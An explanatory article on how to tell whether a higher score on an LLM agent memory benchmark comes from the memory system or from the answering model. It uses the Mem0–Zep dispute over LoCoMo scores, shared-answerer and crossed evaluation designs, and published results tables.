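# How to tell memory gains from answering-model gains in LLM agent benchmarks

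## How a memory benchmark score is produced

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) holds conversations or carries out tasks. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works only on the text in its context window, the input it can read in a single call, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). To recall what a user mentioned last month, an agent therefore needs a memory system, which stores past interactions and later returns some of them. Another part of the agent, the answerer, reads the returned memory and produces the answer. The answerer, which many papers call the reader, is a language model with its prompt and settings.

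A memory benchmark tests the memory system and the answering model together. An evaluator gives the agent a long history, asks questions about it and counts the correct answers. A higher score can come from better memory, but it can just as well come from a stronger model, a better prompt or an extra reasoning step after retrieval. People still tend to read the percentage as a grade for the memory system. A commercial dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to work out the cause of a score from the score alone.

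### The Mem0–Zep dispute

Mem0 and Zep both sell memory software for agents. Mem0's developers tested the two products on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations between two people (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). They reported scores of 66.88% for Mem0, 68.44% for a version of Mem0 that also stores facts as a graph, and 65.99% for Zep.

According to the data-software company Atlan (2026), Zep claimed a much higher score of 84% on LoCoMo, Mem0 recalculated that figure as 58.44%, and Zep countered with 75.14%. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) dates Mem0's recalculation, posted on GitHub, to 8 May 2025. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep admits an error in its earlier calculation, stands by 75.14%, and blames the 65.99% on how Mem0's team set up Zep's software.

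Mem0's objection concerned LoCoMo's "adversarial" questions, which rest on a false or missing premise, so the right response is to decline to answer. *CoMem* (2026) counts 446 of them among 1,986 questions, which leaves 1,540 ordinary ones. Including the adversarial questions cannot explain the whole gap between Mem0's figure of 58.44% for Zep and Zep's own figure of 84%. A score of 58.44% on 1,540 questions means 900 correct answers. Adding a perfect result on the adversarial questions would bring the total to 1,346 out of 1,986, or 67.8%. To reach 84%, Zep would have had to add the adversarial successes to its correct answers while leaving those questions out of the total, or the two companies' runs must have differed in other ways. The runs evidently did differ in other ways, because Zep's figure of 75.14% also leaves out the adversarial questions and is still 16.7 points above Mem0's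 figure for the same product.

### One question through the pipeline

An example from another benchmark, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows where such differences can enter. On 20 May, a user asks how many hours they work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons. In one session in early May, the user had mentioned working an average of 40 hours a week. In another, while asking for help with a résumé, they had mentioned that peak seasons add ten hours, so the correct answer is 50.

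The evaluator first feeds the past sessions to the memory system in order, and the system selects what to store. Some systems keep the raw text. Mem0's 2025 version made two kinds of LLM call. One extracted facts from each new pair of messages, using the ten preceding messages and a running summary as context. The other compared each fact with the ten most similar stored memories to determine whether to add it, update an old memory, delete one or do nothing. The answer can be lost at this stage. For example, an extractor might record that the user wants a new résumé but omit the ten hours. Two of Zep's complaints concern this stage. Mem0's team had given both speakers the role of "user" and appended dates to the message text instead of using the field that Zep's software reads for time.

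The store then holds whatever the writing step produced. For conversations of about 26,000 tokens, Chhikara and colleagues measured 7,000 tokens of stored memory for Mem0 and more than 600,000 for Zep, which kept summaries at every node of a graph. They also found that searches in Zep often failed right after writing, while the same searches did considerably better several hours later, so how long the evaluator waits before asking questions can affect the score.

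When a question arrives, the system searches the store. Most systems convert the question and each stored item into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They then return the *k* items closest to the question, a method called top-*k* retrieval. If the two facts about working hours are in separate memories, a system with *k* = 1 cannot return both. A larger *k* makes success more likely and gives the answerer more to read. In a product comparison that draws on Zep's own published figures, Mem0 lists LoCoMo scores for Zep from 62% in a configuration labelled "5/2" to 83% in one labelled "30/30", a wider range than the gap the companies were arguing over. The labels appear to count retrieved items.

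Software next formats the retrieved items as sentences or structured text such as JSON, with or without dates. Everything up to this point makes up the memory interface, which covers what the system accepts, keeps and passes to the answerer, including its form and amount. The answerer must then infer that the ten hours are in addition to the 40. Any change in score that arises after retrieval, from the model, its instructions, extra reasoning steps or the formatting of the answer, is an answer-time effect. These effects can be large. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the right sessions, its accuracy still varied by up to ten points depending on the layout and the reading instructions.

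Most evaluators use an LLM judge, a separate model that reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's reply and marks the reply right or wrong, because a correct reply such as "Fifty hours, in peak season" may not match the reference answer "50" word for word. Chhikara and colleagues preferred this to counting shared words, because "Alice is born in July" shares most of its words with "Alice was born in March". The score also depends on the judge's grading rule and the accuracy of the answer key. *MemStrata* (2026) graded one saved set of Zep's LoCoMo answers under two rules and got 59.29% and 62.53%, and Penfield Labs, in *We audited LoCoMo*, found that 6.4% of the benchmark's answer key is wrong.

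The last step is to average the question scores, so the result depends on which questions are included. *CoMem*'s own system, with the same answers, scores 48.64% on LoCoMo's 1,540 ordinary questions and 38.27% on all 1,986.

No standard fixes these choices. *SmartSearch* (2026) finds that published systems use different judge models, judge prompts, accuracy measures and subsets of the data. Authors then compare the results. *MemMachine* (2026), for example, compares itself with a fresh run of Mem0 on GPT-4.1-mini and with scores that Zep had published for itself. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists 92.5% for Mem0 and a claimed 94.7% for Zep. Mem0 attributes most of the spread between vendors to the judge, the answering model, and reranking (a second sorting of retrieved items) or other post-processing.

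### What "memory gain" could mean

Write Y(m, a) for the score of memory system m with answerer a, the questions and the judge being the same throughout. A typical comparison of published results sets Y(m₂, a₂) against Y(m₁, a₁), with a different memory system and a different answerer on each side. The difference splits into two parts:

Y(m₂, a₂) − Y(m₁, a₁) = [Y(m₂, a₂) − Y(m₁, a₂)] + [Y(m₁, a₂) − Y(m₁, a₁)]

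Only the memory system changes in the left bracket, and only the answerer changes in the right one. Two published scores give only the sum of the brackets. Separating them requires also running the old memory system with the new answerer. If the judge or the questions differ as well, the two scores are not values of the same function Y, and the equation does not apply.

On LongMemEval, changing the answering model raised the score more than adding a memory system did, though the figures come from separate runs. *State of the Art Results in Agentic Memory* (2025), from Emergence AI, which builds its own memory system, reports results for two OpenAI models given the complete history without a memory system. GPT-4o got 64% right, and o3, which reasons at length before answering, got 76%, 12 points higher. For the memory system Zep, the reported result with GPT-4o, as Mem0 cites it, is 71.2%,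 about seven points above the 63.8% for GPT-4o reading the complete history.

"Memory gain" most naturally means a difference in m while a is held constant, but the baseline could be a rival product, no memory at all, or reading the whole history, and a system can show a gain over one of these and a loss against another. The gain can also depend on the answering model. When Wu and colleagues returned more text from the store, the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply beyond 3,000 tokens, while GPT-4o kept improving past 20,000. A memory system that returns 10,000 tokens could therefore raise the score with GPT-4o and lower it with Llama.

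In an ablation, the evaluator removes or replaces one component of a single system, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures the change in Y.

### The benchmarks

LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues introduced in 2024, consists of conversations between two people over many sessions. Most memory papers use a release with ten conversations. Eazo's *Benchmark Evaluation* divides that release's questions into 841 single-hop (one fact from one place), 282 multi-hop (several facts combined), 321 temporal, 96 open-domain (the conversation plus common sense) and 446 adversarial. *AIM* (2026) gives the average length of the history as 16,000 tokens, while Chhikara and colleagues give 26,000. Papers also seem to use the category names differently. The category scores that Chhikara and colleagues report for Mem0 average out to their overall 66.88% only if the 841 questions that *Benchmark Evaluation*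 calls single-hop are the ones they call open-domain. Comparing gains on "single-hop questions" across papers therefore requires checking which questions each paper means.

LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, each with its own chat history. Its seven question types cover facts stated by the user, facts stated by the assistant, preferences, information combined from several sessions, dates, updated information, and questions the history cannot answer. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in LongMemEval-S, and has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens in a larger version. A third variant, which Wu and colleagues call the oracle setting, gives the answering model only the sessions that contain the answer, so neither storage nor search can fail.

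*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduces MemoryAgentBench. The benchmark has 2,071 questions about histories of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens, which the agent receives in sequential chunks. Much of the material comes from older long-document datasets. The questions test accurate retrieval, learning a task from examples in the history, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting, which means using the later of two contradictory facts. The benchmark also includes a version of LongMemEval rebuilt as five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens, with 300 questions in total, so scores on this version are not comparable with LongMemEval-S scores.

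### No memory and full history

The no-memory floor, Y(none, a), is one of two reference scores that need no memory system. It is the answerer's score without any history, and it is rarely zero. An agent that always replies "I don't know" is right on the 30 unanswerable questions in LongMemEval, or 6% of the total. *CoMem* counts an empty reply to an adversarial question as correct, so an agent that never replies would score 22.5% on the full LoCoMo set under that rule. In practical tasks, the floor can be higher than the score with memory. Supermemory, another vendor, cites a test in which a coding agent solved 26.3% of tasks with no memory, 24.2% with Mem0 and 30.3% with Supermemory's own product.

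For the full-history baseline, Y(full, a), the evaluator pastes the entire history into the context window. If it fits, the answerer receives every relevant sentence, since there is no writing or search step that could lose any. This baseline is hard to beat on LoCoMo. Chhikara and colleagues got 72.90% with it, more than with either version of Mem0, and Zep took this as a sign that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to test memory. Mem0 based the case for its product on token use and speed. The basic version passed 1,764 tokens to the answerer instead of 26,031, and the slowest 5% of its replies took 1.4 seconds or more, compared with 17 seconds or more with the full history.

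In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) studied how long this advantage lasts. With fewer than 150 past conversations, using the full history gave 70–82% accuracy on their harder questions, compared with 30–45% for Mem0. The gap was smaller on plain facts about the user, starting at 94.7% against 77.5%. They explain that a personal history starts from nothing and grows slowly. An hour of conversation a day for four weeks comes to about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of a one-million-token window. By 300 conversations, full-history accuracy had fallen to about 65%. Each full-history answer then took 23 seconds and cost up to $0.09, compared with about $0.001 for Mem0.

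Irrelevant text can mislead the answering model, though, so the full-history score is not an upper limit. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 87.0% on LongMemEval when given only the evidence and 60.6% when given the complete LongMemEval-S histories. A memory system that picks out the right passages could therefore beat the full-history score, at least with models of that generation.

The baseline is also a check on the rest of the pipeline. Memori Labs, one more company with a memory product, has published LoCoMo scores for several of the systems that Mem0's team tested:

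| System | Chhikara and colleagues | Against full history | Memori Labs | Against full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 72.90% | – | 87.52% | – |
| Mem0 | 66.88% | −6.0 | 62.47% | −25.1 |
| Zep | 65.99% | −6.9 | 79.09% | −8.4 |
| LangMem | 58.10% | −14.8 | 78.05% | −9.5 |

The top row contains no memory system, so the 14.6-point difference between its two scores must come from the answerer, the judge or some other part of the procedure. Zep's score rises by 13 points from one pipeline to the other, but most of that rise probably has nothing to do with Zep, because the gap between its score and the full-history score hardly changes. Mem0's score falls, taking it from first to last among the three products. A better answerer or a more lenient judge cannot easily explain that fall, since the baseline rises. The likelier causes are a different version of Mem0 or a different way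 of running it, which is what Zep said about its own 65.99%.

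## Giving every memory system the same answerer

One way to hold the answering model constant is to have each memory system return the text it retrieves instead of an answer. Each system stores and searches the history as usual. A single answerer, with one prompt and one set of settings, then uses each system's text to produce an answer. With this shared answerer *a*, the evaluator measures Y(m₂, *a*) − Y(m₁, *a*) in the notation of the previous section.

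### The procedure

Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, sets out five steps, which the evaluator repeats for every question and every system:

1. Reset: start with an empty store, so that nothing carries over from another user's history.
2. Ingest: feed in the same sessions in the same order, and record the time, model calls and money that writing takes.
3. Build the context: send the question to the system's search function and put whatever comes back into the answer prompt.
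4. Answer: send that prompt to the shared answerer at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable next word and so reduces random variation.
5. Judge: have one judge, with one grading prompt, mark the answer right or wrong.

When many questions concern one history, the evaluator can build the memory store once and save the text each search returns. *TrackMem* (2026), a study of memory for financial conversations, does this and gives two answerers the saved text with the same prompt, so the evidence and its length are the same for both.

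| Part of the test | In a shared-answerer comparison |
|---|---|
| Histories, questions and order of sessions | Same for all systems |
| Answering model and version, prompt, temperature, limit on reply length | Same for all systems |
| Judge model, grading prompt and questions counted | Same for all systems |
| What the system stores and how it searches | Free to vary, since this is what the test measures |
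| Amount and layout of the returned text | Free to vary unless the evaluator sets a limit |
| Embedding model, and the model that writes the memories | Depends on the claim |

The last row depends on what the evaluator wants to show. A customer choosing between two products gets each vendor's embedding model with the product, so a product comparison can leave those parts unchanged. A claim that one way of organising memory is better than another requires the same embedding model and the same writing model on both sides. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this stricter setup. It connects three memory systems through a common adapter and gives them all GPT-4o-mini for their internal work and the same OpenAI embedding model. It also includes a condition with no memory and runs every combination three times because a model can give different replies to the same prompt.

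A shared answerer equalises only the last model call. *EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on LoCoMo with one answer prompt, and their scores ranged from 38.12 to 61.01 under a strict judge. The paper's own system, also called EdgeMem, came first, and CompassMem came second with 58.70. In the versions their developers released, EdgeMem makes one model call per question and uses about 1,000 tokens, while CompassMem makes about 22 calls and uses 41,000 tokens. Most of CompassMem's calls come before the final answer, as the model searches its memory store. Any reasoning in those calls counts as memory in this design, although a reader might consider it part of answering.

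Within these limits, using the same answerer can show whether errors come from the memory system or the answering model. On *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark about data that changes over time, four memory systems scored between 30.41% and 48.30%. BM25, an old method that ranks raw text by shared words, reached 58.28%. The same answering model scored 96.01% when it received the correct evidence, so most of the memory systems' errors must come from what they gave the model.

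### Fixing the store as well

Two complete memory systems with a shared answerer still differ in what they store, how they search and how much they return. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) varies only which memories the answerer sees. For each LoCoMo question, version 3 of Mem0's open-source software retrieves 200 candidate memories from its store. The answerer receives Mem0's ten highest-ranked candidates in one run and ten chosen by MemPursuit, the paper's selection method, in the other. Both runs use the same store, candidates, number of memories, answerer and judge.

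Ordinary ranking scores each memory separately, so several of the ten places can go to restatements of one fact. MemPursuit also starts with the memory closest to the question. It then looks for weights α, none negative and adding up to 1, that bring the weighted sum of the chosen memories' embeddings as close as possible to the question's embedding f(q). What remains is the residual:

r = f(q) − Σ α_m f(m)

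The method next chooses the memory with the largest product f(m)·r, which is the one that points most strongly towards the part of the question not yet covered. It recalculates the weights after every choice.

One LongMemEval question asks how many years older the user's grandmother is than the user. The grandmother is 75 and the user is 32. Mem0 ranked repeated mentions of the 75th birthday above the user's age, which came eleventh and so was not among the ten memories given to GPT-4o-mini. The model answered 52, and anyone who saw only that answer might have blamed its arithmetic. When MemPursuit picked the user's age sixth, the same model correctly answered 43.

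Across LoCoMo's 1,540 ordinary questions, accuracy with ten memories rose by 7.2 points to 81.0%, and with twenty it rose from 79.6% to 85.1%. The ten memories covered every session with relevant evidence for 84.5% of questions, up from 77.1%, which fits with better selection having caused the gain. When both methods return all 200 candidates, selection can make no difference, and the gap between them falls to 0.1 points. A hidden difference in the prompt or the judge would probably have left a larger gap.

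Feng and Fan repeated the test inside four memory systems, each with and without MemPursuit. MemPursuit added 2.5 to 9.3 points with ten memories and 0.3 to 4.9 with twenty. The comparison is slightly less controlled for MemoryBank, which adds neighbouring text after the selection, so its two runs can end up with different amounts of text.

The same paper also compares complete systems under a shared answer prompt. The full MemPursuit pipeline scores 87.08% on LoCoMo, and the baseline labelled Mem0 scores 65.78%. The two systems differ in their stores, their search methods, and the number of memories they return (50 and 60), so the 21-point gap cannot all be attributed to the selection method. The stricter design cannot measure improvements in writing or searching memories, because neither method can select a memory outside the 200 candidates.

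### One change at a time

Wang uses the shared answerer to test several parts of the pipeline in turn. The questions come from LongMemEval-S, and the main answerer is GPT-4o-mini. Two of the seven strategies are versions of raw-history retrieval, a baseline that searches the original conversation without rewriting it into memories. Both split the history into passages of about 512 tokens and return ten. They differ only in the embedding model. One uses MiniLM, a small open model, and the other uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

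| Strategy | What the answerer receives | Cost of writing one history | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The question alone | None | 500 | 2.2% |
| Random text | About 5,000 tokens of random passages | None | 500 | 3.2% |
| Full history | About 115,000 tokens | None | 500 | 49.8% |
| Raw-history retrieval, MiniLM | Ten passages | No LLM calls | 500 | 47.2% |
| Raw-history retrieval, OpenAI | Ten passages | 1 minute, $0.01, no LLM calls | 500 | 53.4% |
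| Self-written notes | Up to 4,096 tokens of notes that the model updates after each session | 90 minutes, $0.34, about 250 LLM calls | 100 | 42.0% |
| Mem0 | Ten extracted memories | 120 minutes, over $0.50, over 1,000 LLM calls | 88 | 72.7% |

The last two strategies were too expensive to run on every question, so the accuracy column can't be read as a ranking. Wang instead relies on six comparisons, each meant to change only one thing.

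| What changes | Strategies compared | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of retrieval | No memory, then MiniLM retrieval, then OpenAI retrieval | 500 |
| Relevance of the text | Random text and MiniLM retrieval | 500 |
| Embedding model | MiniLM retrieval and OpenAI retrieval | 500 |
| Answering model | MiniLM retrieval and full history, with three models | 100 to 500 |
| How much work goes into writing | OpenAI retrieval and Mem0 | 88 |
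| Who controls what is stored | MiniLM retrieval and self-written notes | 100 |

The embedding comparison is the cleanest because the rest of the code is identical. Replacing MiniLM with OpenAI's model raised the number of correct answers from 236 to 267 out of 500 (p = 0.004 by McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two runs disagree). For a question about the length of the user's commute, MiniLM retrieved a passage that mentions "an hour each way" in another context, while OpenAI's model retrieved the passage with the correct answer, 45 minutes. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on questions about dates, questions that combine sessions, and questions about facts the user stated in a single session. It did not change on updated facts, and it fell on preferences and on facts the assistant had stated. A new memory system with a better embedding model could show the same pattern,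 and its developers might well attribute the gains to their design.

Whether Mem0 beats the retrieval baseline depends on the baseline's embedding model. On the 88 questions for which Wang has results from every strategy concerned, Mem0 got 64 right (72.7%), MiniLM retrieval got 54 (61.4%) and OpenAI retrieval got 65 (73.9%). Mem0's writing cost was about 50 times that of OpenAI retrieval.

This result does not show that Mem0 and retrieval are equivalent. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10.8 points in retrieval's favour to 8.4 in Mem0's. The 88 questions cover only two of six types (68 on facts from a single session and 20 that combine sessions). They leave out dates and updated facts, where extraction might help most. Mem0 also used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an older embedding model than the baseline's, which may have lowered its score. Wang excluded a further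 12 Mem0 runs that crashed or returned nothing. Counting them as wrong would leave Mem0 with 64 out of 100. The result does show that an 11-point lead over a MiniLM baseline is poor evidence that extraction helps.

Wang's comparison understates retrieval's lead over self-written notes because the two were scored on different sets of questions. The notes scored 42.0% on 100 questions, while retrieval scored 47.2% on all 500, a gap of 5.2 points. The 100 questions were 70 single-session questions and 30 that combine sessions. According to Wang's breakdown, MiniLM retrieval answered 53 of the 70 and at least two of the 30 correctly, so it scored at least 55% on the same 100 questions, at least 13 points above the notes.

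Changing the answerer changed the order of retrieval and full history:

| Answerer | Questions | MiniLM retrieval | Full history | Full history minus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% | +14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% | −30.7 |

The GPT-4o-mini difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Given the full history, Sonnet replied to 188 of 300 questions that the information was not there. For example, it could not find the name of a Spotify playlist, although the other two models found it in the same text and Sonnet itself reported it correctly from ten retrieved passages. Cutting the history to about 47,000 tokens raised Sonnet's accuracy to 38% on 100 questions, still well below the 61% it reached with retrieval.

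The three models answered different numbers of questions, and the benchmark orders its questions by type, so the mix differs between rows. That does not seem to explain Gemini's result. On the 88 questions from the Mem0 comparison, all among the first hundred, which Gemini also answered, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.2% with the full history and 61.4% with MiniLM retrieval, whereas Gemini scored 14 points higher with the full history. A result from a shared answerer may therefore hold only for that answerer.

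These models are also old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, while *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, from November 2026, uses GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as answerers. Sonnet's trouble with 115,000 tokens is probably weak evidence about current models. The embedding result should stay relevant longer, because the embedding model runs before the answerer receives any input.

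In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger embedding effect with a newer answerer, Qwen3-30B. Replacing MiniLM with a Qwen embedding model raised the raw-history retrieval baseline on LongMemEval-S from 63.2% to 78.0%. LightMem, which stores compact extracted facts, scored 64.0%, so it went from just ahead of the baseline to far behind it. But on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the same replacement changed the baseline score from 56.2% to 56.0%. On LongMemEval-S, it added only one point when each retrieved item was a user message together with the assistant's reply. Because the effect varies, an evaluator has to rerun the baseline to correct for a different embedding model, rather than subtract a standard amount.

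### Rankings that change with the length of the history

A fixed answerer does not guarantee a stable ranking either. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on the chats and emails of invented people. A program generated a timeline of facts about each person, and a language model then wrote the messages. The questions came from the timeline, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered for every system, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, and each run was done three times.

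The main test used 14 people and 275 questions. Because the people were invented, the answerer could not already know the facts about them. The no-memory control scored 15.2%, probably mostly on questions that cannot be answered from the history. Memory systems scored between 89.5% and 96.8%, but pasting in the full history gave 97.9%, so this test does little to show which memory design is best.

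Spencer then generated nine weeks of history for six more people and asked 108 questions as of the end of weeks 3, 6 and 9:

| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated page: a summary of limited size that a model keeps revising | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Vector store: unlimited records, searched by embedding | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph: facts stored as links, each with its source | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
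| Layered: graph and event records, condensed into a page, plus a search for each question | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The curated page was ahead of the graph at week 3 and 12 points behind it at week 9. The answerer cannot be the direct cause, since it never changed. The page has a size limit, so its curator has to drop old material. On questions about the earliest weeks, the page's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. With the full history, the answerer got 160 of 162 such questions right. This makes the dropped material a convincing explanation for the page's losses, even though the systems also differ in how they write, search and use tokens.

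Even the longer histories came to only about 5,000 tokens, against 115,000 in LongMemEval-S, so the week at which the order changed depends on how tight the page's limit was. The reversal also rests on only six people's histories. It held when DeepSeek V3.2 regraded all the answers, with the graph gaining on the page for all six people. But the layered system lost first place under this second judge, with 260 correct answers out of 324 at week 9 against 272 for the full history. Spencer designed the layered system after seeing earlier results on the 14-person test and has released it as a software library, but generated the six longer histories after fixing its design.

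Spencer also checked stored memories against the original timelines. The final answer was wrong 24.2% of the time when the writing step had distorted or lost the fact behind the question, and 1.6% of the time when the stored fact was sound. This is a correlation, and facts that are hard to record may also be hard to answer questions about. All these results come from one answering model, and Spencer considers a second one the most valuable addition.

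### Where the design goes wrong

A shared answerer may ignore what the memory system gives it. *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in MemoryAgentBench's questions on selective forgetting, where the facts in the history are deliberately false. The expected answer to a question about the language Theodor Herzl speaks is "French". The answerer, Qwen3.7-Max, can recognise that this is false and reply "German" from its own knowledge, so the memory system loses the mark even though it retrieved the expected answer.

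Using the same answerer for every memory system does not cancel this error. Suppose system *i* returns the planted fact for a share pᵢ of the questions, the answerer accepts it with probability *f*, and the answerer cannot reach the expected answer any other way. The score is then f·pᵢ, and the difference between two systems is f(p₁ − p₂). If the answerer accepts half the planted facts, a true difference of 20 points appears as 10. The ranking can even change if *f* depends on the format, for instance because the answerer accepts facts more often from a quoted conversation than from a bare note.

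In the *CMI-Mem* experiments, scores on these questions ranged from 15.0 to 66.0 with the same answerer, so the override did not remove the differences. But when a small model and a much larger one wrote the memories under the same prompt, both scored 44.2. The two may have written equally good memories, or the answerer may have hidden a difference. Wang and colleagues kept these questions with a warning and dropped the harder version, which requires chaining several false facts. Giving the answerer the planted fact directly and counting how often its answer follows that fact would provide an estimate of *f*.

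The prompt can also favour one memory format. For LoCoMo, Feng and Fan gave every system the answer prompt from Mem0's software. It presents dated memories from oldest to newest and explains that "User" refers to the main person the memories are about. This suits short notes, which both Mem0 and the MemPursuit pipeline produce, better than a transcript with two named speakers. The advantage cannot have been decisive, because the baseline labelled Mem0 scored only 65.78% with this prompt, but it could matter when systems score within a few points of each other. Using a prompt that was not written for any particular system reduces this risk.

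Other systems return a finished answer, so the evaluator has to leave them out or change their code to extract the evidence. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ArborMem*, apply the shared answering model and a limit of about 32,000 tokens of evidence only where a system supports them. They passed the evidence retrieved by LiCoMemory, one of their baselines, to the shared model. LiCoMemory scored 26.4% on LongMemEval, against 59.4% for Mem0, but the gap was much smaller on their own benchmark, at 72.0% against 76.0%. The LongMemEval score could reflect a poor memory, or evidence in a form that the shared model could not use well. Running LiCoMemory with its own answering step would help to tell which.

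A vendor can fairly object that customers will never use its product with the evaluator's answerer. The best reply is to report the native result, which uses the system's own answering procedure, beside the shared one. Zhou and colleagues did this for six memory systems. In their first experiment, four systems kept their own answer prompts. The other two, Mem0 and MemoryBank, had no answering procedure in the versions tested, so they used the common prompt in both experiments. On LongMemEval-S, the best memory system scored 64.0% and the best raw-history baseline scored 78.0%. In the second experiment, all systems shared one prompt, and raw-history retrieval was still strongest overall across 64 combinations of search method and limit on returned text. In one of those combinations, the corresponding scores were 69.0% and 73.2%. The search method and the amount of text also changed between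 the experiments, so the smaller gap does not measure the prompt's effect.

Raw-history retrieval beat the memory systems in both experiments, so an unsuitable shared prompt probably doesn't explain why they lost. If a system had won with its own answerer but lost with the shared one, its advantage would have depended on how it answers, or on a format that only its own prompt handles well. The opposite result would suggest that the system finds useful evidence but uses it poorly.

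## Changing the answerer while the memory stays fixed

An evaluator who uses only one answerer cannot tell whether the memory systems would rank the same way with another. In Wang's tests, reading the full history beat retrieval by 14 points with one answerer and trailed it by 31 points with another. To check for this, the evaluator can keep what each system stored and have several models answer from it.

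### The crossed design

The evaluator writes each history into each memory system once, saves the store, and has every answerer use it to answer the same questions, with the same prompt and judge. Two systems and two answerers give four scores, one for each combination. Adding answerers can take little compute compared with writing the memories, which took Mem0 over 1,000 model calls per history in Wang's tests.

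Whether the retrieved text stays fixed depends on how the system searches. If it searches by embedding alone, the evaluator can save the retrieved text and give it to every answering model. Some agents let the answering model write its own search queries, so a new model retrieves different text from the same store. The evaluator can then give the new model the text that the old model retrieved, which isolates the effect of answering, or let each model search for itself, which measures searching and answering together.

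Many memory systems also need a language model to write the memories, and papers often use one model for both jobs. Changing that model then changes the memory as well as the answerer. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of its eleven memory systems this way on MINT-Eval, which tests tracking many changing facts. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the graph-based system PlugMem scored 21.5%, nearly five points below retrieval from the raw history with up to two searches. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 37.8%, three points above the same baseline. Luna may have written better memories or made better use of them, and these runs cannot show which. To find out, an evaluator has to test each writing model with each answering model.

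### Two ways to split a difference

Suppose a new agent combines memory system A with answerer a, and an older agent combines memory system B with answerer b. The upper line below splits the difference between their scores in the way already described, measuring the memory part with the new answerer. The lower line measures it with the old one:

Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) = [Y(A, a) − Y(B, a)] + [Y(B, a) − Y(B, b)]

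Y(A, a) − Y(B, b) = [Y(A, b) − Y(B, b)] + [Y(A, a) − Y(A, b)]

The left bracket is the memory part and the right bracket is the answerer part. The two memory parts need not agree, as an invented example shows:

| | Answerer b | Answerer a | Effect of the answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory B | 70 | 79 | +9 |
| Memory A | 73 | 80 | +7 |
| Effect of the memory | +3 | +1 | |

The new agent scores ten points higher than the old one. Memory accounts for one of those points if the evaluator measures it with answerer a, and for three if the evaluator uses answerer b. Both figures are correct, because each is the gain that a customer who keeps that answerer would get by switching to memory A.

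The gap between the two figures is the interaction:

I = [Y(A, a) − Y(B, a)] − [Y(A, b) − Y(B, b)] = 1 − 3 = −2

If the two improvements did not interact, the new agent would score 70 + 3 + 9 = 82, but it scores 80. Averaging each improvement's gain over the two orders in which they can be added gives two points to memory and eight to the answerer. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the total gain, but neither customer would see a two-point gain from the new memory.

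An interaction can change the size of a lead without changing which memory is ahead. Here A leads by three points with answerer b, so an interaction of −2 leaves it one point ahead with the other answerer, while −4 would put it one point behind. Negative interactions can arise because a strong answerer infers what a weak one needs the memory to state explicitly, or because scores near 100% have little room to rise. A positive interaction can mean that the better memory contains information that only the stronger model can use.

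*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every pairing of memory-writing model and answering model, so the effects of the two can be separated. The system, also called ContextFact, stores each fact with the circumstances needed to understand it and summarizes the people, objects and events that recur across sessions. Five models each wrote the memories for LoCoMo, and the same five each answered its 1,540 ordinary questions from every set of memories. The answering model takes no part in the search.

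| Model that wrote the memories | Qwen3.5-27B answers | GPT-4.1-mini answers | Sol 6.1 answers | Sonnet 5.0 answers | Opus 5.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.30% | 86.43% | 88.38% | 89.87% | 93.57% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.84% | 86.75% | 88.96% | 90.06% | 93.38% |
| Sol 6.1 | 85.58% | 87.40% | 87.86% | 88.18% | 93.64% |
| Sonnet 5.0 | 86.49% | 87.01% | 88.77% | 89.94% | 93.31% |
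| Opus 5.5 | 86.17% | 87.21% | 88.51% | 89.94% | 93.96% |

Replacing Qwen with Opus as both memory writer and answerer raises the score by 7.66 points. Changing only the writer adds 0.39 points (six more correct answers) when Opus answers and subtracts 0.13 points (two fewer) when Qwen answers. Changing only the answerer adds 7.27 points with Qwen's memory and 7.79 with Opus's, a difference of 0.52 points that is the interaction between the two changes. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from the answering model, regardless of which change is counted first.

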